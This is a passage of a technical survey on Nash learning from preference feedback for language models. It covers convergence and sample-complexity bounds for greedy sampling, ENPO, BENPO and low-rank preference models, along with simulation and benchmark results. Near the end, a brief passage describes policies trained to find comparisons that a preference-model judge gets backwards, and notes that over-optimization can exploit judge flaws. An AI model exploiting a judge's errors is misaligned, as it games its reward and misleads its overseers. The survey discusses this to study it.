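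*Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) improves the gap to order $\sqrt{k/t}$, which is optimal up to logarithms. The method plays a running average of auxiliary policies and gives less weight to rounds in which the auxiliary and played policies differ too much. For 10,000 responses and a gap of 0.01, the number of comparisons needed falls from $10^{20}$ to $10^8$, leaving out constants and logarithms. A preference game can need this many comparisons because, if one response narrowly beats all the others and the others tie, each comparison tests at most two of the $k$ possible winners.

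The slow rate could matter if two companies trained competing models on a platform that told each company only whether its response had won, because each would then be an uncoupled player. A single developer can also use one policy to collect comparisons and release another to users. The first policy can then explore as much as necessary, and only the released policy has to be close to equilibrium.

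## Faster statistical rates from the KL penalty and the constants they hide

Reaching accuracy $\varepsilon$ usually takes order $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. Estimates from $n$ comparisons have errors of order $1/\sqrt n$, and the proofs in the previous section bound the policy's loss by an amount proportional to those errors. With a KL penalty, the loss is proportional to the square of the error, so order $1/\varepsilon$ comparisons can be enough, although most of the difficulty is in the constants that this rate hides.

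### Why the loss is quadratic in the error

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, first proved the faster rate, for responses with scores rather than for general preferences. A short calculation shows where it comes from. Let $r(y)$ be the reward of response $y$, and let a policy's value be its average reward minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The best policy $\pi_r$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. A learner who has only an estimate $\hat r$ plays the best policy for that estimate, $\hat\pi$, and loses $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi_r)$ in value. Write $e=r-\hat r$ for the error and $\bar e$ for its average under $\hat\pi$. Since $\pi_r$ is proportional to $\hat\pi\,e^{e/\beta}$, the loss equals

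$$\beta\,\log\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\hat\pi}\left[\exp\frac{e(y)-\bar e}{\beta}\right]\le\frac{\delta^2}{2\beta},$$

where $\delta$ is the largest error in size and the inequality is Hoeffding's lemma. Without the penalty, the learner picks the response with the highest estimated reward and can lose up to $2\delta$, because a tiny error can switch the policy entirely from one response to another. The penalty makes the policy move only in proportion to the error, and near the maximum a small move costs little.

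A loss of $\varepsilon$ therefore allows errors of size $\sqrt{2\beta\varepsilon}$, which take order $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ observations to achieve. Zhao and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for small $\varepsilon$ and $\beta<1/4$. With $N$ candidate reward functions, no algorithm can always succeed with fewer than order

$$\min\left\{\frac{\log N}{\beta\varepsilon},\;\frac{\log N}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}$$

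observations. The fast rate thus helps only when $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$ it saves a factor of about 100, and at $\beta=\varepsilon=0.01$ it saves nothing.

The algorithm samples first from the reference policy and then from the policy fitted to those samples. It needs order $\max\{D^2/\beta^2,\,1/(\beta\varepsilon)\}\log N$ observations, where $D$ measures how well the reference covers all responses. The first stage has to reduce every error to about $\beta$. After that, the probabilities that the fitted policy and the best policy assign to each response differ by at most a constant factor, so samples from the fitted policy are as good as samples from the best one. Poor coverage therefore adds a number of observations that doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$, instead of multiplying the $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ term.

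### The same calculation in a preference game

Let $\hat\pi$ be the exact regularized equilibrium of an estimated matrix $\hat P$, and let $x=(P-\hat P)\hat\pi$ be the error in each response's margin against it. The best response to $\hat\pi$ in the true game is proportional to $\hat\pi\,e^{x/\beta}$. As before, let $S$ be half the regularized duality gap. The formula for the gap then gives

$$S(\hat\pi)=\beta\,\log\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\hat\pi}\left[e^{x(y)/\beta}\right]\le\frac{\delta^2}{2\beta},$$

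with $\delta$ now the largest entry of $x$ in size. Skew-symmetry makes the average of $x$ under $\hat\pi$ zero, so no correction for the mean is necessary. Nan and colleagues reach a bound four times as large by a different route. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, prove a quadratic bound for every strongly convex penalty, so the fast rate doesn't depend on the KL divergence in particular.

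The three-response game shows the difference. Suppose a learner with a uniform reference and $\beta=0.1$ estimates the margin of $y_3$ over $y_1$ as 0.4 instead of 0.5 and gets the other two margins right. The estimated equilibrium is $(0.368,0.291,0.340)$, with $S=0.0044$. Halving the error reduces $S$ to 0.0010, less than a quarter of its earlier value. In the original game, halving the error only roughly halves the best opponent's gain, from 0.036 to 0.017.

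For the target $S\le0.05$ from the previous section, the quadratic bound allows margins to be off by 0.1 instead of 0.05, so about 240 comparisons per pair are enough, rather than 960.

The gain disappears if a developer wants the equilibrium of the original game, because this requires a penalty of about $\beta=\varepsilon/(4\log|Y|)$. Substituting this penalty turns order $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ back into order $\log|Y|/\varepsilon^2$.

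### Greedy sampling

The quadratic bound still requires accurate margins on every response that the best opponent might give. The online algorithm of the previous section trains an enhancer to find poorly covered opponents. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu and colleagues drop the enhancer and all confidence bonuses. In each round their algorithm

1. draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy,
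2. asks for one comparison between them,
3. refits the preference matrix to all comparisons by maximum likelihood, and
4. takes the regularized equilibrium of the fitted matrix as the next policy.

This works because the KL penalty keeps every probability under an equilibrium or best-response policy within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of its value under the reference policy, the same bound used in earlier sections. Sampling from the reference can therefore yield any answer that such a policy could produce, though perhaps rarely.

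To turn this into a bound, expand the formula for $S(\hat\pi)$ to second order. The result is at most the variance of $x$, divided by $2\beta$, under some policy between $\hat\pi$ and its best response. The same limit applies to that policy, so averaging over the reference instead costs a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$:

$$S(\hat\pi)\le\frac{e^{1/\beta}}{2\beta}\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\hat\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[(P-\hat P)(y,y')^2\right].$$

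The right-hand side is the squared error on exactly the kind of pair that greedy sampling collects. The eluder coefficient $d$ limits how often such pairs can be surprising, and Wu and colleagues obtain

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}S(\pi_t)=O\!\left(e^{1/\beta}\,d\,\log\frac{|\mathcal P|\,T}{\delta}\right),$$

where $|\mathcal P|$ and $\delta$ are again the number of candidate matrices and the allowed probability of failure. Dividing by $T$ shows that the average policy reaches accuracy $\varepsilon$ after order $1/\varepsilon$ comparisons, up to logarithms. The earlier analysis of Ye and colleagues implies a regret of order $\sqrt T$.

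For fixed datasets, Wu and colleagues report that order $1/\varepsilon$ comparisons suffice when the data cover a single policy. The previous section showed that covering the equilibrium alone can fail in a game, but its examples relied on equilibria that give some responses zero probability. A regularized equilibrium gives positive probability to every response that the reference does, so data that cover it against itself include every pair of these responses. Some pairs can still be very rare. In the example where $y_2$ loses to both other responses and $y_1$ always beats $y_3$, the decisive pair is $y_1$ against $y_3$. With a uniform reference, the equilibrium playing against itself produces that pair about once in 74 comparisons at $\beta=0.1$ and about once in $2.6\times10^{21}$ at $\beta=0.01$.

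### What the bounded ratio costs

The factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is 2.7 at $\beta=1$, about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$, and $2.7\times10^{43}$ at $\beta=0.01$. Lee and colleagues describe the exponent in the greedy-sampling bound as $9/\beta$, which would make the factor $10^{39}$ at $\beta=0.1$, but the derivation above needs only $1/\beta$.

The factor can be much smaller in an easy game, because it never has to exceed $1/p_{\min}$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest reference probability. With a uniform reference over three responses, it is at most 3 for every $\beta$. The exponential matters when a good response is very rare under the reference, the case Nan and colleagues use for their lower bound.

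Their hard instance has three responses. Response $y_1$ always beats $y_2$, $y_2$ always beats $y_3$, and $y_1$ ties with $y_3$. The reference policy assigns probability $e^{-1/(4\beta)}$ to each of $y_1$ and $y_3$ and the rest to $y_2$. At $\beta=0.01$, $y_1$ and $y_3$ each have probability $1.4\times10^{-11}$, yet the regularized equilibrium is about $(0.778,0.013,0.209)$, so the learner has to move almost entirely away from $y_2$.

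INPO, the iterative method from the section on mirror descent, starts at the reference and compares pairs of its own samples. Nearly every pair is $y_2$ against $y_2$. The log-ratios in the loss cancel for these pairs, so every policy fits them equally well. The proof assumes that INPO keeps the reference when it has seen only such pairs, as gradient training would, since the gradient is also zero. The policy therefore does not change until $y_1$ or $y_3$ is sampled. Until then, an opponent can shift to $y_1$ and gain about $1/4$ per comparison, after subtracting the KL penalty, for every small $\beta$.

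Greedy sampling can also get stuck in this game. If the candidates include a matrix in which all responses tie, the first estimate may be that matrix, whose equilibrium is the reference. Both players then answer $y_2$, and comparing $y_2$ with itself can't rule out any candidate. The wait for an informative comparison is again of order $e^{1/(4\beta)}$ rounds. Better analysis might therefore lower the exponent in the greedy-sampling bound, but it can't remove the exponential without an additional assumption.

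### ENPO: exploring without a preference model

Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), the method of Nan and colleagues, adds an explorer to INPO-style training. In round $t$ it does the following:

1. It samples $t$ new pairs, each with one response from an earlier policy and one from the explorer, and estimates how every stored response fares against the current policy.
2. It fits the next policy to the mirror-descent update by regression on all stored pairs. An additional term rewards the policy for keeping its recent responses likely, which holds it near the previous policy.
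3. It chooses a new explorer. This is the policy on whose responses the new policy could still disagree most with some alternative, given how closely the stored pairs constrain that disagreement.

In the hard instance, the explorer would be drawn to $y_1$ and $y_3$, because the stored pairs say nothing about them.

The theorem assumes a finite policy class that contains the reference, the equilibrium, and the exact mirror-descent update of each of its policies except those very close to equilibrium. The log-ratio between any two policies in the class must also be at most $V/\beta$ for a constant $V$. The step size is $2\beta/(1+4\beta^2)$, half the largest plain mirror-descent step with a proven linear rate. Up to logarithms and constants that depend on $V$, the regret is of order

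$$\frac{\sqrt{C\,T}}{\beta^2},$$

where $C$ measures how hard it is for one distribution to cover the pairs that policies in the class produce. With three responses $C$ is at most 9, because a uniform distribution covers all nine ordered pairs. With language models it could be enormous, though it doesn't have to grow as $\beta$ shrinks.

Regret per round hides the number of comparisons. By round $t$ ENPO has stored about $t^2$ responses, and it compares each of them $t$ times with the current policy. A run of $T$ rounds therefore uses about $T^4/4$ comparisons. Accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes order $1/(\beta^4\varepsilon^2)$ rounds, or order

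$$\frac{1}{\beta^{16}\,\varepsilon^{8}}$$

comparisons. This is polynomial in $1/\beta$, as Nan and colleagues set out to show, and they leave smaller batches to future work. But at $\beta=\varepsilon=0.01$ it comes to about $10^{47}$ comparisons before any other constants, roughly the same as $e^{1/\beta}/(2\beta\varepsilon)$ for greedy sampling. The polynomial bound is clearly better only for weaker penalties.

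ENPO avoids preference models and minimax solvers, but it needs an exact search over explorers and alternative policies. Nan and colleagues replace that search with a surrogate when they train language models.

### BENPO: logarithmic regret without the exponential

Their second method, Bonus-Explorer ENPO (BENPO), combines the quadratic bound with deliberate exploration. Like greedy sampling, it refits a preference matrix after every comparison and plays the regularized equilibrium. It draws a response $y_t$ from that policy, then searches all possible responses for the one whose comparison with $y_t$ is most uncertain, rather than drawing the second response from the reference.

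This removes the factor $e^{1/\beta}$. The quadratic bound depends on the largest squared error over opposing responses, and BENPO asks about the response where that error could be largest. With high probability,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{Gap}_\beta(\pi_t)=O\!\left(\frac{d\,\log(T|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{\beta}\right).$$

Since $d$ usually grows like $\log T$, the regret is of order $(\log T)^2$. The dependence on $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$ matches Zhao and colleagues' lower bound for rewards. Ye and colleagues' enhancer is a whole policy chosen before the main policy's response is known, whereas BENPO bases its choice on the response it has just drawn.

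The constants are moderate in a small game. In the three-response game at $\beta=0.1$, with the 9,261 candidate matrices from the previous section, the explicit constants in BENPO's proof guarantee an average $S$ of 0.05 after about 4 million comparisons, similar to the 3.8 million for the online algorithm of Ye and colleagues. Guaranteeing 0.005 takes about 51 million comparisons for BENPO and 380 million for the online algorithm, because BENPO's count grows like $1/\varepsilon$ and the online algorithm's like $1/\varepsilon^2$. The quadratic bound derived above would divide BENPO's counts by roughly four.

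Each comparison requires an equilibrium oracle, which the updates from earlier sections can approximate when the matrix is known. The search is harder because it runs over all responses and, for each response, over all pairs of candidate matrices that agree with the past data. With $10^{500}$ possible responses, an exact search is infeasible.

### Low-rank preferences

Lee and colleagues remove the exponential by assuming structure instead of searching. Each response has a known vector of $d$ features, $\phi(y)$, such as a network's internal representation, and

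$$\Pr(y\text{ beats }y')=\mu\!\left(\phi(y)^\top\Theta\,\phi(y')\right),$$

where $\mu$ is a known increasing function, for example the logistic function, and $\Theta$ is an unknown skew-symmetric matrix. They call this the generalized bilinear preference model. (From here on, $d$ is the number of features, not the eluder coefficient.)

$\Theta$ has rank at most $2r$, so in suitable coordinates the score of $y$ against $y'$ is a sum of $r$ terms of the form $u_1v_2-u_2v_1$, where $(u_1,u_2)$ describes $y$ and $(v_1,v_2)$ describes $y'$. A single term can represent either Bradley–Terry preferences or a cycle. If every response has the form $(s,1)$, the term is the difference between the two responses' values of $s$, as in the Bradley–Terry model. If three responses are at equal angles around a circle, each beats the next. With 4,096 features, a general skew-symmetric matrix has about 8.4 million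 free parameters, while one of rank 2 has about 8,200.

The paper analyzes greedy sampling with one change, which is that the second response comes from an exploration policy whose responses cover all directions in feature space. $C_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ under that policy. It can't exceed $1/d$ for features of length at most 1. With the logistic function, the regret is at most of order

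$$\min\left\{\frac{d^4(\log T)^2}{\beta\,C_{\min}},\;\frac{d^2\sqrt T\,\log T}{\sqrt{C_{\min}}}\right\},$$

leaving out constants that depend on $\mu$. The second bound doesn't involve $\beta$, so a weak penalty does no harm beyond losing the fast rate.

The assumption removes the difficulty in Nan and colleagues' example. With an exploration policy that gives all three responses equally often, a few comparisons are enough to learn that $y_1$ beats $y_2$. But a developer may not have such a policy. Lee and colleagues suggest querying several models or sampling at different temperatures, which diversifies responses but doesn't guarantee a large $C_{\min}$.

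Even for ideal features, with $C_{\min}=1/d$, the first bound still grows with the dimension $d$ like $d^5/\beta$. Lee and colleagues calculate that the bound of Wu and colleagues is of order $e^{1/\beta}d^3r$ for this model. With $r=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the bound of Wu and colleagues is smaller once $d$ exceeds about 47. At $\beta=0.01$, the bound of Lee and colleagues is smaller for any realistic $d$.

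Neither of these bounds benefits much from low rank, because eluder-type measures grow like $d^2$ whatever $r$ is. A second algorithm, explore-then-commit, uses low rank by collecting comparisons from the exploration policy for a fixed time, fitting a low-rank matrix, and then playing that matrix's equilibrium for the rest of the run. Its regret is of order $C_{\min}^{-2}\sqrt{rT/\beta}$, with no explicit power of $d$. However, the theorem requires $T$ to be at least of order $d\,r/C_{\min}^4$. For ideal features this is $d^5r$, or about $10^{18}$ comparisons with 4,096 features and $r=1$.

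### When the logarithm wins

| Method | Regret after $T$ rounds | Dependence on $\beta$ | Coverage | Oracle | Computable with language models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, two stages (rewards only) | not stated as regret; order $1/\varepsilon$ observations | $1/\beta$, plus an initial $1/\beta^2$ | reference must cover all responses | best policy for a known reward | approximately |
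| Ye and colleagues, enhancer | $\sqrt T$ | not exponential | the enhancer seeks it | equilibrium and most uncertain opponent | only with a substitute enhancer |
| Wu and colleagues, greedy sampling | $\log T$ | $e^{1/\beta}$ | from the bounded ratio | equilibrium | approximately |
| Nan and colleagues, ENPO | $\sqrt T$, with about $t^3$ comparisons in round $t$ | $1/\beta^2$ | the explorer seeks it | policy fit and explorer search | only with a substitute explorer |
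| Nan and colleagues, BENPO | $\log T$ | $1/\beta$ | the explorer seeks it | equilibrium and search over all responses | no |
| Lee and colleagues, greedy sampling | $(\log T)^2$ or $\sqrt T$ | $1/\beta$ or none | exploration policy covers all features | equilibrium | approximately, given good features |
| Lee and colleagues, explore-then-commit | $\sqrt T$ | $1/\sqrt\beta$ | exploration policy covers all features | one equilibrium | approximately, given good features |

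The logarithmic entries leave out the eluder coefficient, which usually adds another factor of $\log T$.

With all other factors equal, a regret of $e^{1/\beta}\log T$ is smaller than $\sqrt T$ once $T$ exceeds about 210 at $\beta=1$, $3.4\times10^{11}$ at $\beta=0.1$, and $3\times10^{91}$ at $\beta=0.01$. Lowering $\beta$ as the run gets longer doesn't help a developer who cares about the original game. Lee and colleagues show that no choice of $\beta$ reduces the exponential bound to order $T^{1-c}$ for any fixed $c>0$. The best choice, $\beta$ of order $1/\log T$, gives a regret of order $T/\log T$.

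With a constant of $1/\beta$ instead of $e^{1/\beta}$, the logarithmic bound falls below $\sqrt T$ after about 8,000 comparisons at $\beta=0.1$ and 2 million at $\beta=0.01$. Nan and colleagues use penalties of 0.0025 and below in their language-model runs. At 0.0025, the logarithmic bound would fall below $\sqrt T$ after about 50 million comparisons with the constant $1/\beta$, and after about $10^{353}$ with $e^{1/\beta}$.

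## What simulations and language-model experiments show

Simulations of small games test the convergence theorems most directly, because a computer can evaluate all the margins and calculate the exact duality gap after each update. Researchers can't do this for a language model, so they report win rates.

### Exact simulations

Zhou and colleagues drew random games with ten responses, choosing each win probability uniformly between 0 and 1, and ran exact updates on a table of probabilities. On a logarithmic scale, EGPO's gap in the regularized game falls in a straight line until it reaches the limit of numerical precision, as expected under linear convergence. Plain mirror descent nearly matches EGPO at larger penalties, and EGPO's lead is largest at $\beta=0.01$. A trial step should matter even more at $\beta=0.001$, but the lead is smaller there, possibly because they used a learning rate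 of 0.0002 instead of 0.02 and the damping from a trial step grows with the square of the step size.

Two of the other methods do not converge linearly to the equilibrium. Online IPO draws its pairs from the current policy and converges more slowly even with exact updates, as expected when rare responses receive tiny updates. Nash-MD converges linearly at first but then levels off. Zhou and colleagues think this confirms Nash-MD's theorem, in which a fixed step leaves an error floor. However, their simulations fix the reference's weight in the geometric mixture at 0.125, whereas the theorem sets it to $\eta\beta$. By the fixed-point calculation for Nash-MD, the mixture then settles at the equilibrium for a penalty of $\beta/0.875$, about 14% larger than the intended $\beta$, and smaller steps would not remove this error.

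Random games also contain many preference cycles. If an independent fair coin flip decides which response is preferred in each pair, any three responses form a cycle with probability $1/4$, so a game with ten responses contains 30 such cycles on average. These cycles favor methods that damp rotation.

Chen and colleagues, three of whom also worked on EGPO, measured the gap in the original game. With ten responses and exact updates, optimistic multiplicative weights converges linearly on all their test matrices. The regularized methods, run at $\beta=0.001$, level off at a nonzero gap that depends on the penalty. With a uniform reference policy, the earlier bias bound limits this remaining gap to about 0.005.

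SPPO, MPO and ONPO, which fit each new policy with an inner loop, failed to converge despite an extensive search over settings. Chen and colleagues suggest that the 10 inner steps they used per update were too few, but these methods already took 3 to 10 times as long to run as the others. ONPO's failure is the most informative because its ideal update is the same as that of optimistic multiplicative weights. However, the inner loop may not be the only cause, because ONPO's published loss uses pairs from the current policy, while the successful method used uniformly sampled pairs.

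### Neural policies on synthetic games

In Chen and colleagues' games with 100 responses and a neural policy, optimistic multiplicative weights still outperformed the other methods. Tiapkin and colleagues used a harder task in which one network plays many games. Each game has 100 responses, and the network receives a random $2\times2$ matrix that determines the preferences. They used $\beta=0.01$ and a uniform reference, tuned the learning rate for every method, and averaged over 25 random seeds.

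Nash Prox reached the lowest gap. EGPO's two steps did not stabilize training, and online DPO, which assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, diverged. A moving-average anchor, which has no proof, also gave lower gaps than the periodic copying that the theorem covers.

The EGPO results of the two groups are compatible, because the experiments differ in several ways:

| | Zhou and colleagues | Tiapkin and colleagues |
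|---|---|---|
| Policy | one table of probabilities | one network for many games |
| Games per run | 1 | 128 new games per batch |
| Optimizer | the exact update | Adam |
| Best method | EGPO | Nash Prox |

EGPO's theorem covers only the setting in the first column. Adam rescales the step for each parameter separately, so EGPO's gradient steps with Adam no longer equal the exact update, even for a tabular policy. Each research group also found its own method best.

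A smaller experiment by Tiapkin and colleagues supports this reading. They ran online IPO, EGPO and Nash Prox on rock-paper-scissors with three parameters, $\beta=0.01$ and the reference policy $(11/18,1/3,1/18)$. Here EGPO's trial step did stabilize training, especially early on, and Nash Prox did better later. The difficulty in the larger experiment therefore seems to come from the network or the sampling rather than the trial step.

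In both experiments, the baselines' gap rose and fell during training. Tiapkin and colleagues see this as a sign that last-iterate guarantees need a strong enough penalty. But the gap can rise while a policy approaches equilibrium, so an uneven curve can't show that a method fails to converge, although a gap that stays high can. In the three-response game, for example, the extragradient update from $(0.500,0.250,0.250)$ lowers the divergence but raises the gap in the original game from 0.250 to 0.261. The gap also varies by a factor of two as a policy circles the equilibrium at a constant distance. Chen and colleagues also saw an uneven gap and recommend analyzing the divergence instead.

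### EGPO and Nash Prox on language models

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. A second copy of Gemma-2-2B, trained on public preference data, served as the judge that defined the true preferences. They trained each method for 10 epochs at $\beta=0.1$ with responses of up to 64 tokens, then compared checkpoints on 100 test prompts with 10 responses per prompt. The table shows the best checkpoint of each method.

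| Method | Win rate against the reference | Win rate of EGPO against it |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 77.4% | – |
| Nash-MD | 72.9% | 54.2% |
| Plain mirror descent | 72.8% | 57.2% |
| MPO | 71.9% | 52.1% |
| Online IPO | 66.8% | 64.8% |
| Nash-MD with policy gradients | 55.2% | 73.6% |

EGPO beats every method it is compared with, but its lead over MPO is small. If the 1,000 comparisons were independent, a win rate near one half would have a standard error of up to 1.6 percentage points. But responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, and in the extreme case the 100 prompts would count as 100 observations, with a standard error of up to 5 points. The same judge supplied the training signal, selected the checkpoints and scored the results.

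MPO's ranking depends heavily on when training stops. Its win rate against the reference stays between 57% and 59% for six epochs, rises to 71.9% in the seventh and drops to 66.3% by the tenth. EGPO reaches 75.7% by the fourth epoch and then fluctuates between 75% and 77%.

Tiapkin and colleagues trained the language model Gemma-3-4B on about 80,000 general prompts. A 2-billion-parameter judge guided the training, and a separate model, Gemma-3-27B, did the final scoring. Nash Prox won 94.3% of comparisons against the supervised fine-tuned model, 53.4% against online DPO and 56.3% against online IPO. The last two figures have 99.9% confidence intervals of ±1.7 percentage points.

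These figures leave out the comparisons, about 40% of the total, in which the judge changed its choice when the two responses swapped places. Counting those as ties would reduce Nash Prox's win rates to roughly 52% against online DPO and 54% against online IPO.

Tiapkin and colleagues attribute Nash Prox's advantage to its second anchor, but some of it may come from being freer to move away from the original model. They chose each method's settings by its win rate against the fine-tuned model, which gave $\beta=0.001$ for Nash Prox and 0.01 for the other two. Nash Prox adds a penalty of 0.01 for moving away from its moving anchor, so its total penalty is about the same as the other methods', but its penalty for moving away from the original model is one-tenth of theirs.

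The Nash Prox paper did not run Nash-MD or EGPO on language models because it estimated that each configuration would take about 1,000 GPU-hours. Its own runs took about 11 hours on three GPUs, one of them for the judge, or roughly 33 GPU-hours. Nash-MD is slow mainly because the algorithm requires sampling from the geometric mixture, while EGPO is slowed mainly by its published code, which repeatedly moves the optimizer's data out of memory and back. A better implementation of EGPO could avoid this, but for now no one has directly compared it with Nash Prox on a language model.

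### INPO and ONPO on public benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that INPO raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 16.0% to 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 10.2% to 37.8% on Arena-Hard. Both benchmarks compare a model's answers with those of a fixed GPT-4 model, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The scores are now mainly of historical interest because far stronger models have replaced both the trained models and the judge.

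In the later ONPO paper, Zhang and colleagues started from the same fine-tuned model and ran SPPO and INPO again. The AlpacaEval scores, which correct for the length of the answers, were:

| Method | INPO paper (2024) | ONPO paper (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 32.8% | 38.5% |
| INPO | 42.6% | 44.2% |
| ONPO | – | 48.6% |

The ONPO paper describes ONPO's lead as consistent with its faster theoretical rate. However, SPPO's score rose by 5.7 points from one paper to the next, more than ONPO's 4.4-point lead over INPO. On Arena-Hard, INPO led slightly, 37.0% to 36.4%. The evidence for ONPO is stronger on Mistral-7B, where it beat INPO by 42.8% to 35.3% on AlpacaEval and by 29.7% to 25.3% on Arena-Hard.

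INPO ran for only three iterations, which the ONPO paper describes as typical in practice. Three iterations are too few to identify a convergence rate. Benchmark noise would hide the difference between an error that falls like $1/T$, with relative values of 1, 0.50 and 0.33, and one that is multiplied by 0.55 each iteration, with values of 1, 0.55 and 0.30.

In the INPO paper, removing the KL penalty lowered the AlpacaEval score from 42.6% to 41.6% and the Arena-Hard score from 37.8% to 36.5%. These drops are small, but the policy has little time to drift from the reference policy in a run of three iterations.

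### Why a win rate is not a duality gap

A policy farther from equilibrium can have a higher win rate against the reference. In the three-response game, suppose the reference is $(0.1,0.8,0.1)$. A policy that always answers $y_1$ beats it 85% of the time, while the uniform equilibrium policy wins 50%. A researcher who selected checkpoints by this win rate would choose the first policy, although it always loses to $y_3$ and has the largest possible gap.

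Win rates give lower bounds on the gap. If some opponent beats a policy with probability $w$, the policy's gap is at least $2w-1$. EGPO beat Nash-MD 54.2% of the time and the reference policy 77.4% of the time, so, ignoring sampling error, their gaps are at least 0.084 and 0.548. EGPO beat every other method in the table, so the table gives no useful lower bound on EGPO's own gap, though an opponent that nobody has trained might still beat it easily.

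Researchers who study games look for such an opponent by training one. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes training new agents to exploit frozen checkpoints of an agent that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. The new agents won about 1.0 units per round against an early checkpoint but only about 0.25 against more advanced ones. These figures are lower bounds on what an opponent could win, since a better-trained one might win more.

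The same test would work for preference games. A developer could freeze the final policy, train a second model to beat it according to the judge, and measure the second model's win rate on new prompts. Because the opponent stays fixed, training the second model is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem and would take roughly one more training run. None of the language-model experiments above includes this test.

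Exploitability estimates for language models exist for simpler games. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) had six models play a version of matching pennies, a two-action game in which any predictable player loses. An opponent fitted to half of each model's replies and tested on the other half earned between 16% and 56% more than its equilibrium payoff. When the models had access to a randomizer, the gain fell to between roughly zero and 14%.

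So models often fail to randomize well when a game requires it. But these models chose an action from a description of the game, whereas Nash learning trains the response probabilities directly. The result shows that researchers can measure exploitability in language models, but it doesn't show how exploitable a Nash-trained policy is.

### When the judge is a model

Even an exact duality gap would be based on the judge's preferences rather than people's. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) defines the gap using the population's true preferences, but its algorithm can query only an imperfect model of them. By the earlier bound for errors in the margins, if the judge is off by 5 percentage points, the true gap can be 0.1 even when the measured gap is zero.

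A judge's average error may be much smaller than the errors that training finds. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, trained policies to search for comparisons that a judge might get backwards. Training used no human labels, so the policies searched for pairs on which several preference models disagreed. In tests with a synthetic source of true preferences, the trained policies produced more pairs with both high disagreement and a reversed preference than the reference policies did. Over-optimization could lead a policy to such pairs even without a deliberate search.

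Scoring with a separate judge, as Tiapkin and colleagues did, reduces this risk because a response that exploits flaws in one judge may not score well with another. It doesn't help with errors that both judges share, such as a bias toward longer answers.

### How cyclic are real preferences?

Nash learning has its clearest advantage over reward models when preferences contain cycles, but the language-model results offer little evidence of cycles. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, MPO beats Nash-MD and both beat the reference, so a single ranking is consistent with all three results. They nevertheless describe their judge as non-transitive, because MPO has a lower win rate than Nash-MD against the reference. Those two win rates differ by only about one point.

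Two other results suggest that the gains don't depend on cyclic preferences. Zhang and colleagues also trained INPO with a Bradley–Terry reward model as the judge, which cannot produce cycles. INPO scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval, compared with 28.3% for iterative DPO with the same judge. In the language-model runs of Tiapkin and colleagues, online DPO beat online IPO in 52.8% of comparisons, although online DPO had diverged on their cyclic synthetic games.

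Language models can have cyclic preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) repeatedly asked models to choose between pairs of items and found cycles in the combined choices. The paper explains these cycles as a mixture of several rankings, each consistent in itself, which is also how the three people in the opening section produce a cycle. Such cycles matter for Nash learning when a language model is the judge, but they are not evidence about human preferences.

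*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) splits preferences into a transitive part, which scores can represent, and a cyclic part, which they can't. Applying a split like this to human comparisons could indicate how much a reward model misses. But a dataset with only two responses per prompt cannot contain a cycle, so any cyclic part estimated from it depends on how the fitted model generalizes across prompts.

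Noise also creates false cycles. If three responses are exactly tied and one person compares each pair once, the outcomes form a cycle a quarter of the time. To tell a real cycle from chance, researchers need repeated comparisons of all three pairs. If each response beats the next in the cycle 60% of the time, researchers need about 100 comparisons per pair to put each win rate two standard errors above 50%, or about 300 human judgments for three responses to one prompt.
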